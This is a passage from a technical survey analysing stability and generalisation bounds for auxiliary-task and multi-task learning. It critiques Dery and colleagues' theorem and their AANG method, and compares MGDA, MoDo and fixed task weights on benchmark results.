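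Without convexity, the bound also depends on when the auxiliary steps come. With these constants, it is about 0.009 after one epoch of end-task training, which is 10,000 steps of $0.1/t$. Suppose another 10,000 steps on a second task follow. By Zheng and colleagues' theorem, if the step size keeps falling, the distance between the runs can at most double, and the bound rises to 0.013. If the step size restarts at 0.1, the distance can grow by a factor of about 27,000, and the bound rises to 0.93. After a third task with another restart, their bound becomes the number of end-task steps divided by $n_e$, which limits the chance that SGD used the replaced example at all. Here that ratio is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

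Training on the end task second with the continuing schedule gives a bound of 0.00002. But the step sizes for the end task then add up to only 0.07, so with gradients of norm at most 1, the end task can hardly change the model.

### The branch with the smoother task

The second branch replaces the average smoothness with $\lambda_*\beta_*$, which is never larger than $\beta_e$. Dery and colleagues point out that the bound therefore always grows more slowly with $T$ than the single-task bound. However, the bound also includes the term $cL\rho$, which does not shrink as the end-task sample grows.

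The second branch usually gives a larger bound than the first. With $\beta_e = \beta_a = 10$, equal sampling weights and the other constants as before, it gives 1.1 even for Δ = 0, compared with 0.014 from the first. The second branch can give the smaller bound when the end task is very rough and SGD rarely samples it. With $\beta_e$ = 1,000, $\beta_a = 10$ and $\lambda_e = 0.1$, the first branch gives 0.36, while the second gives 0.27 for Δ = 0, 0.33 for Δ = 1 and 0.39 for Δ = 2. But with a hundred times as many end-task examples and steps, the first branch falls to 0.25, while the second stays at 0.27 for Δ = 0, because it does not tend to zero when the number of epochs is fixed.

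The formula that Dery and colleagues present as their main result is a simplification of this second branch. They write $p$ as $\gamma/N'$, where $N' = n_e + n_a$ is the total number of examples and $\gamma = \lambda_e N'/n_e$. Dropping the smaller terms and the constants, and taking Δ to be much larger than $2L$ (which two losses with gradients of norm at most $L$ cannot satisfy), they obtain

$$\varepsilon \lesssim \Delta^{\frac{1}{1 + c\lambda_*\beta_*}} \Big( \frac{\gamma T}{N'} \Big)^{\frac{c\lambda_*\beta_*}{1 + c\lambda_*\beta_*}} .$$

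They read two recommendations off this formula: choose auxiliary tasks that resemble the end task, and use more auxiliary data.

### The missing curvature

Both branches account for the rarer use of each end-task example through $p$. A smoother average loss enters through $\bar\beta$, and in the first branch it helps only if $\beta_a$ is below $\beta_e$. Neither branch includes the effect of curvature that pulls the runs together, because the proof does not account for steps on shared examples that shrink the distance between them. Smoothness limits how fast a gradient can change, but not in which direction, so a bowl and an upside-down bowl with the same $\beta_a$ have the same bound.

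Including the curvature is straightforward. Let the end-task loss be non-convex and the auxiliary loss $m$-strongly convex, with $\alpha_t \le 2/(\beta_a + m)$. The average growth factor is then at most

$$1 + \alpha_t(\lambda_e\beta_e - \lambda_a m) .$$

If $\lambda_a m$ exceeds $\lambda_e\beta_e$, the auxiliary steps contract the distance faster than the end-task steps can expand it. The argument for strongly convex auxiliary losses then gives

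$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2\lambda_e}{(\lambda_a m - \lambda_e\beta_e)\, n_e}$$

for any number of steps, with no burn-in and no need for the step size to shrink.

For example, let $\beta_e = \beta_a = m = 10$ and $\lambda_e = 0.25$, again with $L = 1$, $n_e$ = 10,000 and 100,000 steps of $0.1/t$. The first branch of the theorem gives 0.007, while the bound with curvature is 0.00001. Much of this stability arises because the auxiliary task dominates the solution. The minimum of the combined loss lies within $r = 0.25/7.5$, or about 0.033, of the auxiliary task's minimum, so the end-task loss can be at most 0.033 lower at the combined minimum than at the auxiliary one. Very strong weight decay has the same drawback, and a norm penalty is the simplest auxiliary loss with the required curvature.

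Auxiliary losses for neural networks, such as the loss for predicting masked words, are not strongly convex in the weights. They may still curve upwards in some directions along the training path, but neither this argument nor the theorem shows that they do.

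## Does the mixed-training bound justify choosing similar tasks and adding auxiliary data?

The mixed-training bound does not justify choosing similar tasks or adding auxiliary data. A more similar auxiliary task can lower the bound by at most a factor of two, and the size of the auxiliary dataset cancels out of the bound. Both may still be good advice, because similar tasks and extra data can lower the end-task training loss, which the theorem does not cover.

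Dery and colleagues draw both recommendations from the simplified form of their theorem:

$$\varepsilon \lesssim \Delta^{\frac{1}{q+1}} \Big(\frac{\gamma T}{N'}\Big)^{\frac{q}{q+1}}, \qquad q = c\lambda_*\beta_*, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda_e N'}{n_e} .$$

The right-hand side of the bound falls when the gradient dissimilarity Δ falls and, with γ fixed, when the total number of examples $N'$ grows. The objections to using this as a reason to choose similar tasks and add auxiliary data rely only on the theorem's definitions and assumptions, but the paper does not raise them.

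### Similar tasks

The simplified formula keeps only Δ from the sum $\Delta + 2L$ in the full bound. Dery and colleagues describe this as the case of a sufficiently different auxiliary task, but under the theorem's own assumptions Δ can never exceed $2L$. With the $2L$ restored, similarity matters much less. Δ enters the full bound only through

$$\rho = (1 - \lambda_*)(\Delta + 2L),$$

which doubles as Δ goes from 0 to its maximum of $2L$. The bound depends on ρ through a power of $1/(q+1)$, which is below 1, so it at most doubles too. When Δ = 0, the simplified formula gives zero, but the full bound keeps the contribution from $2L$.

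Even this doubling comes from the loose step in the proof, which uses $\Delta + 2L$ where the Lipschitz property alone gives $2L$. The theorem therefore holds without Δ, and the bound for Δ = 0 applies to every auxiliary task, however little it resembles the end task.

A different proof can make real use of similarity. Suppose that every example of the rougher task has a gradient within Δ of the smoother task's average gradient, at all parameter values. Comparing the rougher task's gradient with that average at both $w$ and $w'$ gives

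$$\lVert \nabla f_\circ(w') - \nabla f_\circ(w) \rVert \le 2\Delta + \beta_* \lVert w' - w \rVert .$$

The bound then holds with $\bar\beta = \beta_*$ and $\rho = 2(1 - \lambda_*)\Delta$, and this ρ does vanish with Δ. But the assumption is very strong. If the end task is the rougher one, any two of its examples must have gradients within 2Δ of each other, so when Δ is small, replacing one example has little effect on training even without an auxiliary task.

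Dissimilarity does its damage elsewhere. In the earlier two-parameter example, it raised the training and test losses equally and left the gap unchanged. The paper that introduced the assumption on Δ also uses it for a different quantity. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data*, bound the excess risk, which is the population risk of the trained model minus the lowest possible one. They fine-tune with weight $a$ on the end task and $1 - a$ on reused pretraining data, and their bound is of order

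$$\frac{a \log(n_e\Delta^2/a)}{n_e} + (1 - a)\,\delta^2 .$$

Here $\delta^2$ is the largest mean squared distance, over the course of training, between the end task's gradient and the gradient on a pretraining example. Reusing pretraining data shrinks the first term but increases the second. If all the constants were 1, with $n_e$ = 1,000 and Δ = 1, lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the first term from 0.0069 to 0.0038. The bound as a whole would fall only if δ were below about 0.08.

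Liu and colleagues therefore select the parts of ImageNet closest to the target data in the pretrained network's feature space. With a self-supervised pretrained model, this improved on ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 2.93 per cent across eight image-classification datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing similar data.

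Gradient similarity can also be a useful guide in practice. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.65 between gradient similarity and measured task relationships across the 66 pairs of tasks in Tox21, a molecular dataset with 12 tasks. More similar tasks also help more in the linear networks of Milanesio and colleagues, but they do so by reducing gradient noise.

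### More auxiliary data

Substituting the definition of γ into the simplified formula removes the total sample size:

$$\frac{\gamma}{N'} = \frac{\lambda_e}{n_e} .$$

The full bound does not depend on $n_a$ either. Apart from the constants that describe the two losses, it depends only on the sampling weights, the number of steps and the number of end-task examples.

Dery and colleagues state in a footnote that their advice holds at fixed γ, which they achieve by adjusting $\lambda_e$. Since $\lambda_e = \gamma n_e/N'$, holding γ fixed while $N'$ grows means sampling the end task less. To separate the two effects, take a small end task with $n_e$ = 1,000, $L = 1$ and $\beta_e = 10$, a smoother auxiliary task with $\beta_a = 2$, and 10,000 steps of size $0.1/t$. The average-smoothness branch gives:

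| Auxiliary examples | $\lambda_e$ | γ | Expected uses of each end-task example | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The last row follows the paper's advice, with nine times as much auxiliary data as the first row and γ still at 1. Its bound is about 16 times smaller than the first row's, but the third row has the same bound with no extra data. In both of the last two rows, the end-task steps add up to only about 0.1 on average. Because gradients have norm at most 1, those steps can lower the end-task loss by at most about 0.1.

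Dery and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their appendix. They write that increasing $N'$ also increases γ unless $\lambda_e$ falls. They also warn that setting $\lambda_e = 0$ might reduce the generalisation error but would greatly increase the training error, since the model would not be trained on the end task.

In *MetaVLA* (2025), a paper on adapting robot-control models, performance fell when six auxiliary tasks were added to four main tasks. Total training stayed at 75,000 steps, so the steps per task dropped from 18,750 to 7,500. Extending training to 187,500 steps restored the original number per task but improved performance only slightly, so the reduced training per task accounted for at most part of the drop.

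Extra auxiliary data can help in a way that the bound does not capture. In the two-parameter example, let the auxiliary labels have the correct mean but the same noise variance of 1 as the end-task labels. With an auxiliary weight of 0.09, the expected losses on the rare kind of input depend on the number of auxiliary examples as follows:

| Auxiliary examples | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
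| 1 | 0.810 | 0.1 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.1 | 0.546 |
| 100 | 0.409 | 0.1 | 0.509 |
| unlimited | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.505 |

With more auxiliary data, the auxiliary optimum is estimated more precisely, which lowers the training and test losses by the same amount. The gap between them does not change because the end-task example has the same influence on the solution however much auxiliary data is added.

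### The bound on a small dataset

The same small task shows how far apart the theorem's two branches can be. All the bounds in this table are for 10,000 steps of $0.1/t$:

| Training | Branch | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| end task alone | single-task theorem | 0.090 |
| half auxiliary, $\beta_a = 10$ | average smoothness | 0.045 |
| half auxiliary, $\beta_a = 2$ | average smoothness | 0.015 |
| half auxiliary, $\beta_a = 2$, Δ = 0 | smoother task | 1.6 |
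| half auxiliary, $\beta_a = 2$, Δ = 2 | smoother task | 2.9 |

Sampling the end task half as often lowers the bound from 0.090 to 0.045, and the smoother auxiliary loss lowers it further to 0.015. Neither reduction depends on task similarity or auxiliary sample size. The branch of the bound that the simplified formula comes from is vacuous.

At Δ = 0.01, the simplified formula gives 0.018, which looks informative, but the full expression it comes from still gives 1.6. The alternative proof, in which ρ goes to zero as Δ does, gives a bound below 0.015 only if Δ is below about 0.005, or half a per cent of the largest possible gradient norm.

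As in the last section, the advantage of mixing disappears when both runs do the same amount of end-task training. With steps of $0.2/t$, the bound for the mixed run is 0.092, compared with 0.063 for 5,000 steps of $0.1/t$ on the end task alone.

### How AANG chooses its objectives

Dery and colleagues present AANG, short for Automating Auxiliary Learning, as a practical method guided by the two recommendations. It builds auxiliary objectives for text from four choices: which text to use, how to corrupt it, which part of the context the model may use, and what it must predict. The language model BERT, for instance, learns to restore masked or replaced words from the context on both sides, while GPT models predict the next word of intact text from the words before it. Some combinations of these choices give objectives that earlier work had not explored. One of the most useful in the experiments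 corrupts the text as BERT does but lets the model use only the context to the left.

The main version has 24 objectives, all of which use the end task's own training text. Some of them ask for the end-task label itself, predicted from a corrupted input, for example. At each training step, AANG does the following:

1. It samples three or six of the 24 objectives.
2. It gives each sampled objective $k$ a weight $w_k$ proportional to the exponential of a sum of learned scores. Each of the four choices has a score, and so does the particular combination. Because objectives with a choice in common share its score, AANG can adjust the weight of an objective that it did not sample.
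3. It takes a gradient step on the joint loss $\lambda_e f_e + (1 - \lambda_e)\sum_k w_k f_k$.
4. It updates the scores and $\lambda_e$ to reduce the end-task loss on a validation set.

The last step uses META-TARTAN, a method that Dery, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Should We Be Pre-training?*, had developed for one or two auxiliary objectives. Its starting point is how the validation loss after one gradient step of size α depends on an objective's weight:

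$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{val}}(w_{t+1})}{\partial w_k} \approx -\alpha\, \langle \nabla f_k(w_t),\, \nabla f_{\text{val}}(w_t) \rangle .$$

An objective therefore gains weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient. Applied directly, this rule puts nearly all the weight on the end task, because a step on the end task makes the most immediate progress. To prevent this, Dery and colleagues compute the validation gradient through a separate output layer, which they train briefly on end-task examples while the rest of the network stays fixed. On the ACL-ARC dataset, this improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.7 points.

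According to the AANG paper, aligning the gradients serves the first recommendation because it reduces one of the terms that contribute to Δ. Expanding the square shows which term:

$$\lVert \nabla f_a - \nabla f_e \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla f_a \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla f_e \rVert^2 - 2\langle \nabla f_a, \nabla f_e \rangle .$$

A larger inner product means the gradients are closer only if their norms do not grow too much. If the end-task gradient is (1, 0), an auxiliary gradient of (3, 0) has a larger inner product with it than (1, 0) does, but is at distance 2 from it instead of 0. Δ is the largest distance between the gradients over all parameter values, while META-TARTAN compares them only at the current one. META-TARTAN's rule makes more sense as a direct attempt to lower the validation loss, by improving the fit or narrowing the generalisation gap.

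### Results on five text tasks

Dery and colleagues tested AANG on five small classification datasets, starting from the pretrained language model RoBERTa. The tasks were to identify the reason one paper cites another (ACL-ARC), relations between scientific terms (SciERC), interactions between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt), partisan news articles (Hyperpartisan) and the stance of a text towards a topic (SE-2016-6). The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, the single auxiliary objective that did best on average (a BERT-style one) and the 24 objectives. The scores are F1 for the first two datasets and accuracy for the others.

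| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Fine-tuning | One objective | 24 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 1,688 | 139 | 66.03 | 70.08 | 73.26 |
| SciERC | 3,219 | 974 | 77.96 | 81.48 | 82.98 |
| ChemProt | 4,169 | 3,469 | 82.10 | 84.49 | 83.91 |
| Hyperpartisan | 515 | 65 | 93.39 | 96.84 | 98.46 |
| SE-2016-6 | 2,497 | 1,249 | 70.37 | 72.70 | 72.46 |
| average | | | 77.97 | 81.12 | 82.21 |

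A single auxiliary objective accounts for 3.15 of the 4.24 points gained over fine-tuning. The remaining 1.09 points are much less certain. Dery and colleagues tested the difference between the best multi-objective and the best single-objective method on each dataset, and the p-values range from 0.09 to 0.94. The lowest is for ChemProt, where the single-objective method did better.

The gains from 24 objectives are largest on the smallest test sets. On Hyperpartisan, the 1.62-point gain over one objective is about one of the 65 test articles. On ACL-ARC, the gain is 3.18 points, but the single-objective scores have a standard deviation of 4.70 between runs. AANG's own figures are averages over only three seeds. The single-objective figures for ACL-ARC, SciERC and ChemProt are identical to the ten-seed averages in the 2021 paper.

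The number of objectives sampled per step also had a small effect. Dery and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset by cross-validation. Using three objectives for every dataset would have given an average of 81.86, and using six would have given 82.07.

They see the improvement from 81.55 with 3 objectives to 82.21 with 24 as support for adding auxiliary data, reasoning that more objectives increase the effective amount of data. But all 24 use the same text, so the improvement came without new examples. The weighting also seems to matter. With equal, fixed weights on the sampled objectives, the 24 averaged 81.07, no better than the single BERT-style objective with a learned weight, though the fixed weights gave the highest score on SciERC (83.37).

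Dery and colleagues tested the data advice more directly on ACL-ARC by adding 16 objectives based on other computer-science papers, with ten times as much text as the task itself. The score rose from 73.26 to 73.70, which they do not consider significant. With 139 test examples, 0.44 points of accuracy would be less than one example. They suggest that the larger set of objectives made it harder to find a combination with a small Δ, and that a marked improvement would need much more text.

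### Why the theorem does not cover these experiments

The theorem assumes that replacing an end-task example leaves the auxiliary data unchanged. This is not true of the 24 objectives, because each of them also trains on the end-task text. If SGD sampled one task at a time, the chance of using the replaced text at any step would be

$$\frac{\lambda_e}{n_e} + \frac{\lambda_a}{n_e} = \frac{1}{n_e} ,$$

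exactly as in training on the end task alone. The factor of $\lambda_e$ in the average-smoothness bound then disappears. In the small example above, the bound with $\beta_a = 2$ doubles to 0.031, and an equally smooth auxiliary task no longer lowers the single-task bound at all.

AANG descends on the joint loss, so it does not sample one task at a time either. On most of the datasets, its batches contain 128 end-task examples. At that batch size, one pass through ACL-ARC takes about 13 steps, so there is hardly any burn-in. The theorem also assumes fixed sampling weights, but AANG learns $\lambda_e$ and $w_k$ from the training data, so two runs on neighbouring datasets would learn different values.

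The optimiser was AdamW, not SGD. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a single step can change every parameter by roughly the step size α, even where the gradient is tiny. With $p$ parameters, the length of the step can reach about $\alpha\sqrt{p}$, compared with at most $\alpha L$ for SGD. For a network with 100 million parameters, $\sqrt{p}$ is 10,000.

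### What the experiments support

The best-supported finding is that training on the auxiliary and end-task losses together works better than training on them in sequence. In 2021, Dery and colleagues compared the two approaches over ten random seeds. The auxiliary objective was to restore masked words in the task's own text, and joint training weighted the two losses equally.

| Dataset | In sequence | Together | p-value |
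|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 67.74 | 70.48 | 0.040 |
| SciERC | 79.53 | 80.81 | 0.038 |
| ChemProt | 82.17 | 84.29 | below 0.001 |

Both versions use the same text, so neither the similarity of the auxiliary task nor the amount of data can explain the difference. Learned and equal weights gave similar results here. The advantage of learned weights was clearer when the only auxiliary text came from other papers in the field, with gains of 0.6 to 2.1 points over three seeds. Relying more on validation performance makes sense when the usefulness of the auxiliary data is less certain.

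The 2021 experiments also support using more auxiliary data, provided the increase is very large. In this comparison, the model trained first on text from the same field and then on the end task. The smaller set of text was ten times the size of the end task's training data, and the larger set was about 10,000 times the size.

| Dataset | Ten times | About 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 68.60 | 72.49 |
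| SciERC | 76.44 | 79.97 |
| ChemProt | 80.76 | 86.54 |

Since fine-tuning comes afterwards, the extra text does not take training steps from the end task, and the gains cannot come from a lower $\lambda_e$. On ChemProt, training on the larger amount of text also scored 2.6 points higher than using AANG's 24 objectives.

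## What changes when every task matters?

When every task matters, training can no longer improve one task at the expense of another. Some methods therefore recompute the task weights at every step to find a direction that lowers all the losses at once. This makes the weights depend on the training data, so replacing one example changes them as well as the parameters. For strongly convex losses, the best stability bound for such a method holds only if the weights hardly change.

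### Two gradients that conflict

Suppose $K$ tasks share the parameters $w$ and have losses $f_1, \dots, f_K$. The simplest approach is to fix weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ that sum to 1 and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. That sum is a single loss, so the earlier bounds for SGD apply to it. But a step that lowers the weighted sum can raise some individual losses.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two task losses are (1, 1) and (−5, 1). With a weight of 1/2 on each task, the combined gradient is (−2, 1). A gradient descent step with a small learning rate α lowers the second loss by about 11α but raises the first by about α.

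The multi-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Here the weights are 5/6 and 1/6, the combined gradient is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses by about α. In general, a small enough step against the shortest combination $g$ lowers every loss unless $g$ is zero. This is because $\langle \nabla f_k, g \rangle \ge \lVert g \rVert^2$ for every task $k$; otherwise, shifting a little weight to task $k$ would make $g$ shorter. However, the average loss falls more slowly with MGDA, by about α in this example compared with 5α for equal weights.

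If the shortest combination is zero, no direction lowers every loss to first order, and the model is Pareto stationary. Theorists use the length of the shortest combination, called the Pareto measure below, to judge how far training still has to go. This is a weak criterion, because a model at the minimum of one task has a Pareto measure of zero however badly it does on the others. All the weight can go on that task, whose gradient is zero.

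Small changes in the gradients can also change MGDA's weights sharply. For the gradients (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), the weights are equal and the combined gradient is (1, 0). If the second gradient changes to (1.0002, −0.01), all the weight moves to the first task and the combined gradient becomes (1, 0.01), a change fifty times as large as the change in the second gradient. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, prove that when the gradients are well separated, the change in MGDA's direction is at most proportional to the change in the gradients. In general, they can guarantee only a bound of the order of the square root of that change.

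### Letting the weights learn

Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, study a method with a dial between fixed weights and MGDA. They call it MoDo, for multi-objective gradient with double sampling. At each step it draws two training examples independently. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the matrices whose columns are the $K$ task gradients on each example. MoDo first updates the weights and then the parameters:

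$$\lambda_{t+1} = \Pi\big( \lambda_t - \gamma\, J_1^\top J_2\, \lambda_t \big), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \tfrac{1}{2}(J_1 + J_2)\, \lambda_{t+1} .$$

Here γ is the step size for the weights, and Π projects onto the non-negative weights that sum to 1. The full method also allows a small penalty on the squared weights. On average, the first update is a gradient step towards the shortest combination. It needs two examples because the square of one noisy gradient is, on average, larger than the square of the mean gradient. For example, if a gradient is 1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean is 0 but its square is always 1. The product of two independent draws averages to 0, which is the square of the mean.

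With γ = 0 the weights stay fixed, and with a large γ MoDo behaves like MGDA. In the example above, one noise-free step with γ = 0.01 moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.56, 0.44), and further steps take them towards (5/6, 1/6).

### Two distances that feed each other

In this setting every training example contributes to all $K$ losses, as a photograph with several kinds of label would, so replacing one example affects every task. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the parameters of the two runs, as before, and let $\zeta_t$ be the distance between their weights.

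Assume that every loss is μ-strongly convex and β-smooth, with gradients of norm at most $L$ along the training path. Chen and colleagues prove that MoDo's parameters stay in a bounded region, so such an $L$ exists without any projection of the parameters. A step on shared examples then satisfies

$$d_{t+1} \le (1 - \alpha\mu)\, d_t + \alpha \sqrt{K} L\, \zeta_{t+1},$$
$$\zeta_{t+1} \le (1 + \gamma K L^2)\, \zeta_t + 2\gamma \sqrt{K} L \beta\, d_t .$$

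Strong convexity still pulls the two runs' parameters together, but different task weights turn the same gradients into different steps, which pushes the parameters apart again. Different parameters in turn produce different gradients, which drive the weights apart. Each step samples the replaced example with probability at most $2/n$. When this happens, it adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance between the parameters and at most $2\gamma\sqrt{K}L^2$ to the distance between the weights.

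Chen and colleagues track the squares of these distances. Without the squares, the two inequalities have a simple joint solution, which one can check by induction for $\alpha \le 2/(\beta + \mu)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\, d_t \le \frac{4L}{\mu n} (1 + \gamma a)^t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\, \zeta_t \le \frac{4}{\sqrt{K}\, n} \big[ (1 + \gamma a)^t - 1 \big], \qquad a = K L^2 \Big( 1 + \frac{2\beta}{\mu} \Big) .$$

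For fixed weights, the bound on the parameters is $4L/(\mu n)$ however long training lasts. This is twice the single-task value because it accounts for two draws per step but not for the halved weight of each gradient. For γ above zero, the bound grows exponentially unless γ is at most of order $1/T$.

For two tasks with $L = \beta = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $a = 42$. With fixed weights, the distance is at most 0.004. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the bound passes 1 after about 1,300 steps, but with $\gamma = 1/(aT)$ the bound never exceeds 0.011.

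But a γ that small hardly changes the weights. Each step moves them by at most $\gamma\sqrt{K}L^2$, so over the whole of training they move by at most 0.034. To resolve the conflict in the earlier example, they would have to move by 0.47. Chen and colleagues' own theorem has a similar restriction, which limits the movement to less than 0.06 for two tasks without the penalty on the weights. Under it, they bound the mean squared distance between the runs by order

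$$\frac{1}{n} \Big( \alpha + \gamma + \frac{1}{n} \Big) .$$

With very small steps this is of order $1/n^2$, which matches their lower bound.

### Three rates that pull on γ

The rates for MoDo concern gradients rather than losses. The optimisation error is the Pareto measure on the training data, and the gap is the population value of this measure minus its training value. Chen and colleagues therefore define stability by how much the task gradients change when one example is replaced. They show that the expected gap is at most four times this change, plus a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

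For non-convex losses they use only the fact that the probability of MoDo drawing the replaced example at least once is at most $2T/n$, so they do not need the coupled recursion. If the gradients have bounded mean squares, this is enough to bound the gap by a term of order $\sqrt{T/n}$, for any step sizes and any way of choosing the weights. The bound allows much larger steps than Hardt and colleagues' $c/t$, but it is not useful beyond a single epoch.

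Conflict avoidance is the third quantity. Its error is the squared distance between MoDo's expected direction and MGDA's direction with exact gradients, averaged over training. Without constants, and with no penalty on the weights, the rates are:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| optimisation error | $1/\sqrt{\alpha T} + \sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{\gamma}$ |
| gap, strongly convex with γ at most of order $1/T$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
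| gap, all other cases | $\sqrt{T/n}$ |
| conflict-avoidance error | $1/(\gamma T) + \sqrt{\alpha/\gamma} + \gamma$ |

No single choice of γ is best for conflict avoidance, the generalisation gap and the optimisation error. Conflict avoidance requires γ to be much larger than both $1/T$ and α, so that the weights can keep up with the changing gradients. The good bound on the generalisation gap requires γ to be no larger than about $1/T$, and the optimisation error is smallest when γ is zero.

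| Losses | Steps $T$ | α | γ | Population Pareto measure | Conflict-avoidance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly convex | $n^2$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | below $T^{-1}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | no guarantee |
| non-convex | $n^{2/3}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/6}$ | does not shrink |
| non-convex | $n^{4/5}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ |

If all constants were 1, reducing the population measure to 0.1 would take 100 examples in the first row, a million in the second and ten billion in the third. Fixed weights also achieve the rates in the first two rows.

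Chen and colleagues quote a rate of $n^{-1/6}$ for strongly convex losses with conflict avoidance. That rate uses the settings in the second row, where the conflict-avoidance error does not shrink. A slightly larger γ makes the error shrink slowly and gives a rate as close to $n^{-1/6}$ as one likes.

This trade-off is between upper bounds, and nobody has shown that moving weights must make training less stable. Chen and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{T/n}$ is the right order for their measure of stability on non-convex losses, but their example uses identical tasks, so the weights make no difference.

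### A milder trade-off in 2026

Two results from July 2026 suggest that avoiding conflict is less of a disadvantage than it had seemed. They concern stochastic multi-gradient descent (SMG), which computes MGDA's weights from a random batch of examples and uses larger batches as training goes on. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) proves that SMG's squared Pareto measure on the training data falls at a rate of $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. The 2023 analysis had given a rate of only $T^{-1/4}$.

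The new proof relies on the length of the shortest combination of gradients, which never changes by more than the gradients do, whereas the earlier proof relied on the combination's direction, which can change abruptly. In the example with nearly equal gradients, the direction moved by 0.01 but the length changed by only 0.00005. ChatGPT 5.4 came up with the proof strategy while Chen was preparing homework for a graduate course. Huang and Chen obtain the same rate for a method that switches to fixed weights when the gradients nearly coincide, so it doesn't have to compute the weights at those steps.

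Neither paper covers generalisation, but one can combine the new rate with the 2023 argument about the gap. If the batch at step $t$ contains $t$ examples, SMG has drawn about $T^2/2$ examples after $T$ steps, so the gap is of order $T/\sqrt{n}$. (Chen and colleagues give $\sqrt{T/n}$ for SMG too, but they assume a fixed batch size.) With $T = n^{1/3}$, the optimisation error and the gap are both of order $n^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms. The conflict-avoidance error, which falls like $T^{-1/2}$ for SMG, is of the same order.

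For non-convex losses, then, avoiding conflict need not worsen the $n^{-1/6}$ rate. The guarantee is still weak in practice, because with 10,000 examples it requires stopping training after about 22 steps.

### What happened in the experiments

On a synthetic strongly convex problem, Chen and colleagues found the pattern their bounds suggest. Raising γ brought MoDo closer to MGDA's direction but increased both the optimisation error and the gap. On a non-convex problem with two parameters, MGDA reached the best achievable training trade-offs from all three starting points, while training with fixed weights got stuck from some of them. But one of MGDA's solutions had a high population loss.

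They also trained a network on MNIST with three losses for the same labels, and averaged the test results over ten runs:

| Method | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Huber loss | Pareto measure on test data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed weights | 0.307 | 0.0132 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |
| MGDA | 0.364 | 0.0135 | 0.0019 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| MoDo | 0.318 | 0.0131 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |

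MGDA had the best Pareto measure and by far the worst cross-entropy. It gives more weight to losses with small gradients, because these make the combined gradient short, and the Huber loss is the smallest of the three. The generalisation gaps differ by no more than the variation between runs, so this comparison gives no evidence that changing the loss weights during training harms generalisation.

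The other experiments used two collections of images of office objects in several visual styles, and NYU-v2, a set of indoor scenes. The figures are the average percentage by which each method did worse than separate models trained for each task, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Fixed weights | MGDA | MoDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 2.56 ± 0.37 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 2.26 ± 0.31 |
| Office-home | 2.85 ± 1.08 | 5.29 ± 0.47 | 2.24 ± 0.48 |
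| NYU-v2 | 3.98 ± 0.70 | 6.25 ± 0.38 | 3.21 ± 0.34 |

MoDo did best on all three, but its lead over fixed weights was about one standard deviation or less. Chen and colleagues tuned every method on validation data, and MoDo includes fixed weights as a special case, so one would expect it to do at least as well. MGDA did worst throughout. On NYU-v2 it cut the average error in estimating surface orientation from 23.8 to 22.3 degrees, but its segmentation score dropped from 52.0 to 46.4. In Huang and Chen's later tests on Office-home, fixed weights and SMG were about equal, at 4.63 and 4.42 per cent.

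Every figure in the table is positive, so none of the methods matched separate models on average. Avoiding gradient conflict limits how much tasks harm each other during training, but it does not make them help each other.

### Tasks with unequal amounts of data

Whether tasks help each other matters most for a task with little data. MoDo's analysis does not cover the case where one task has less data than the others, because all its tasks share the same examples. Neither does Zhang's multi-task stability, which assumes equal sample sizes. With fixed sampling weights, the convex stability bound can be as small for a task with little data as for one with more, but only because SGD trains on the smaller task less often.

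Zakerinia and Lampert (2025) use a different argument, PAC-Bayes, in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*. Training returns a probability distribution $Q_k$ over models for each task $k$, and predictions come from a model drawn at random from $Q_k$. The bound increases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q_k \Vert P)$, which measures how far $Q_k$ has moved from a reference distribution $P$, the prior. All tasks share the prior, and training can learn it from their data, which adds a term $C$ to the bound.

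Let task $k$ have $n_k$ examples, training error $\hat r_k$ and expected error $r_k$, and write $\mathrm{kl}(\hat r | r)$ for the divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

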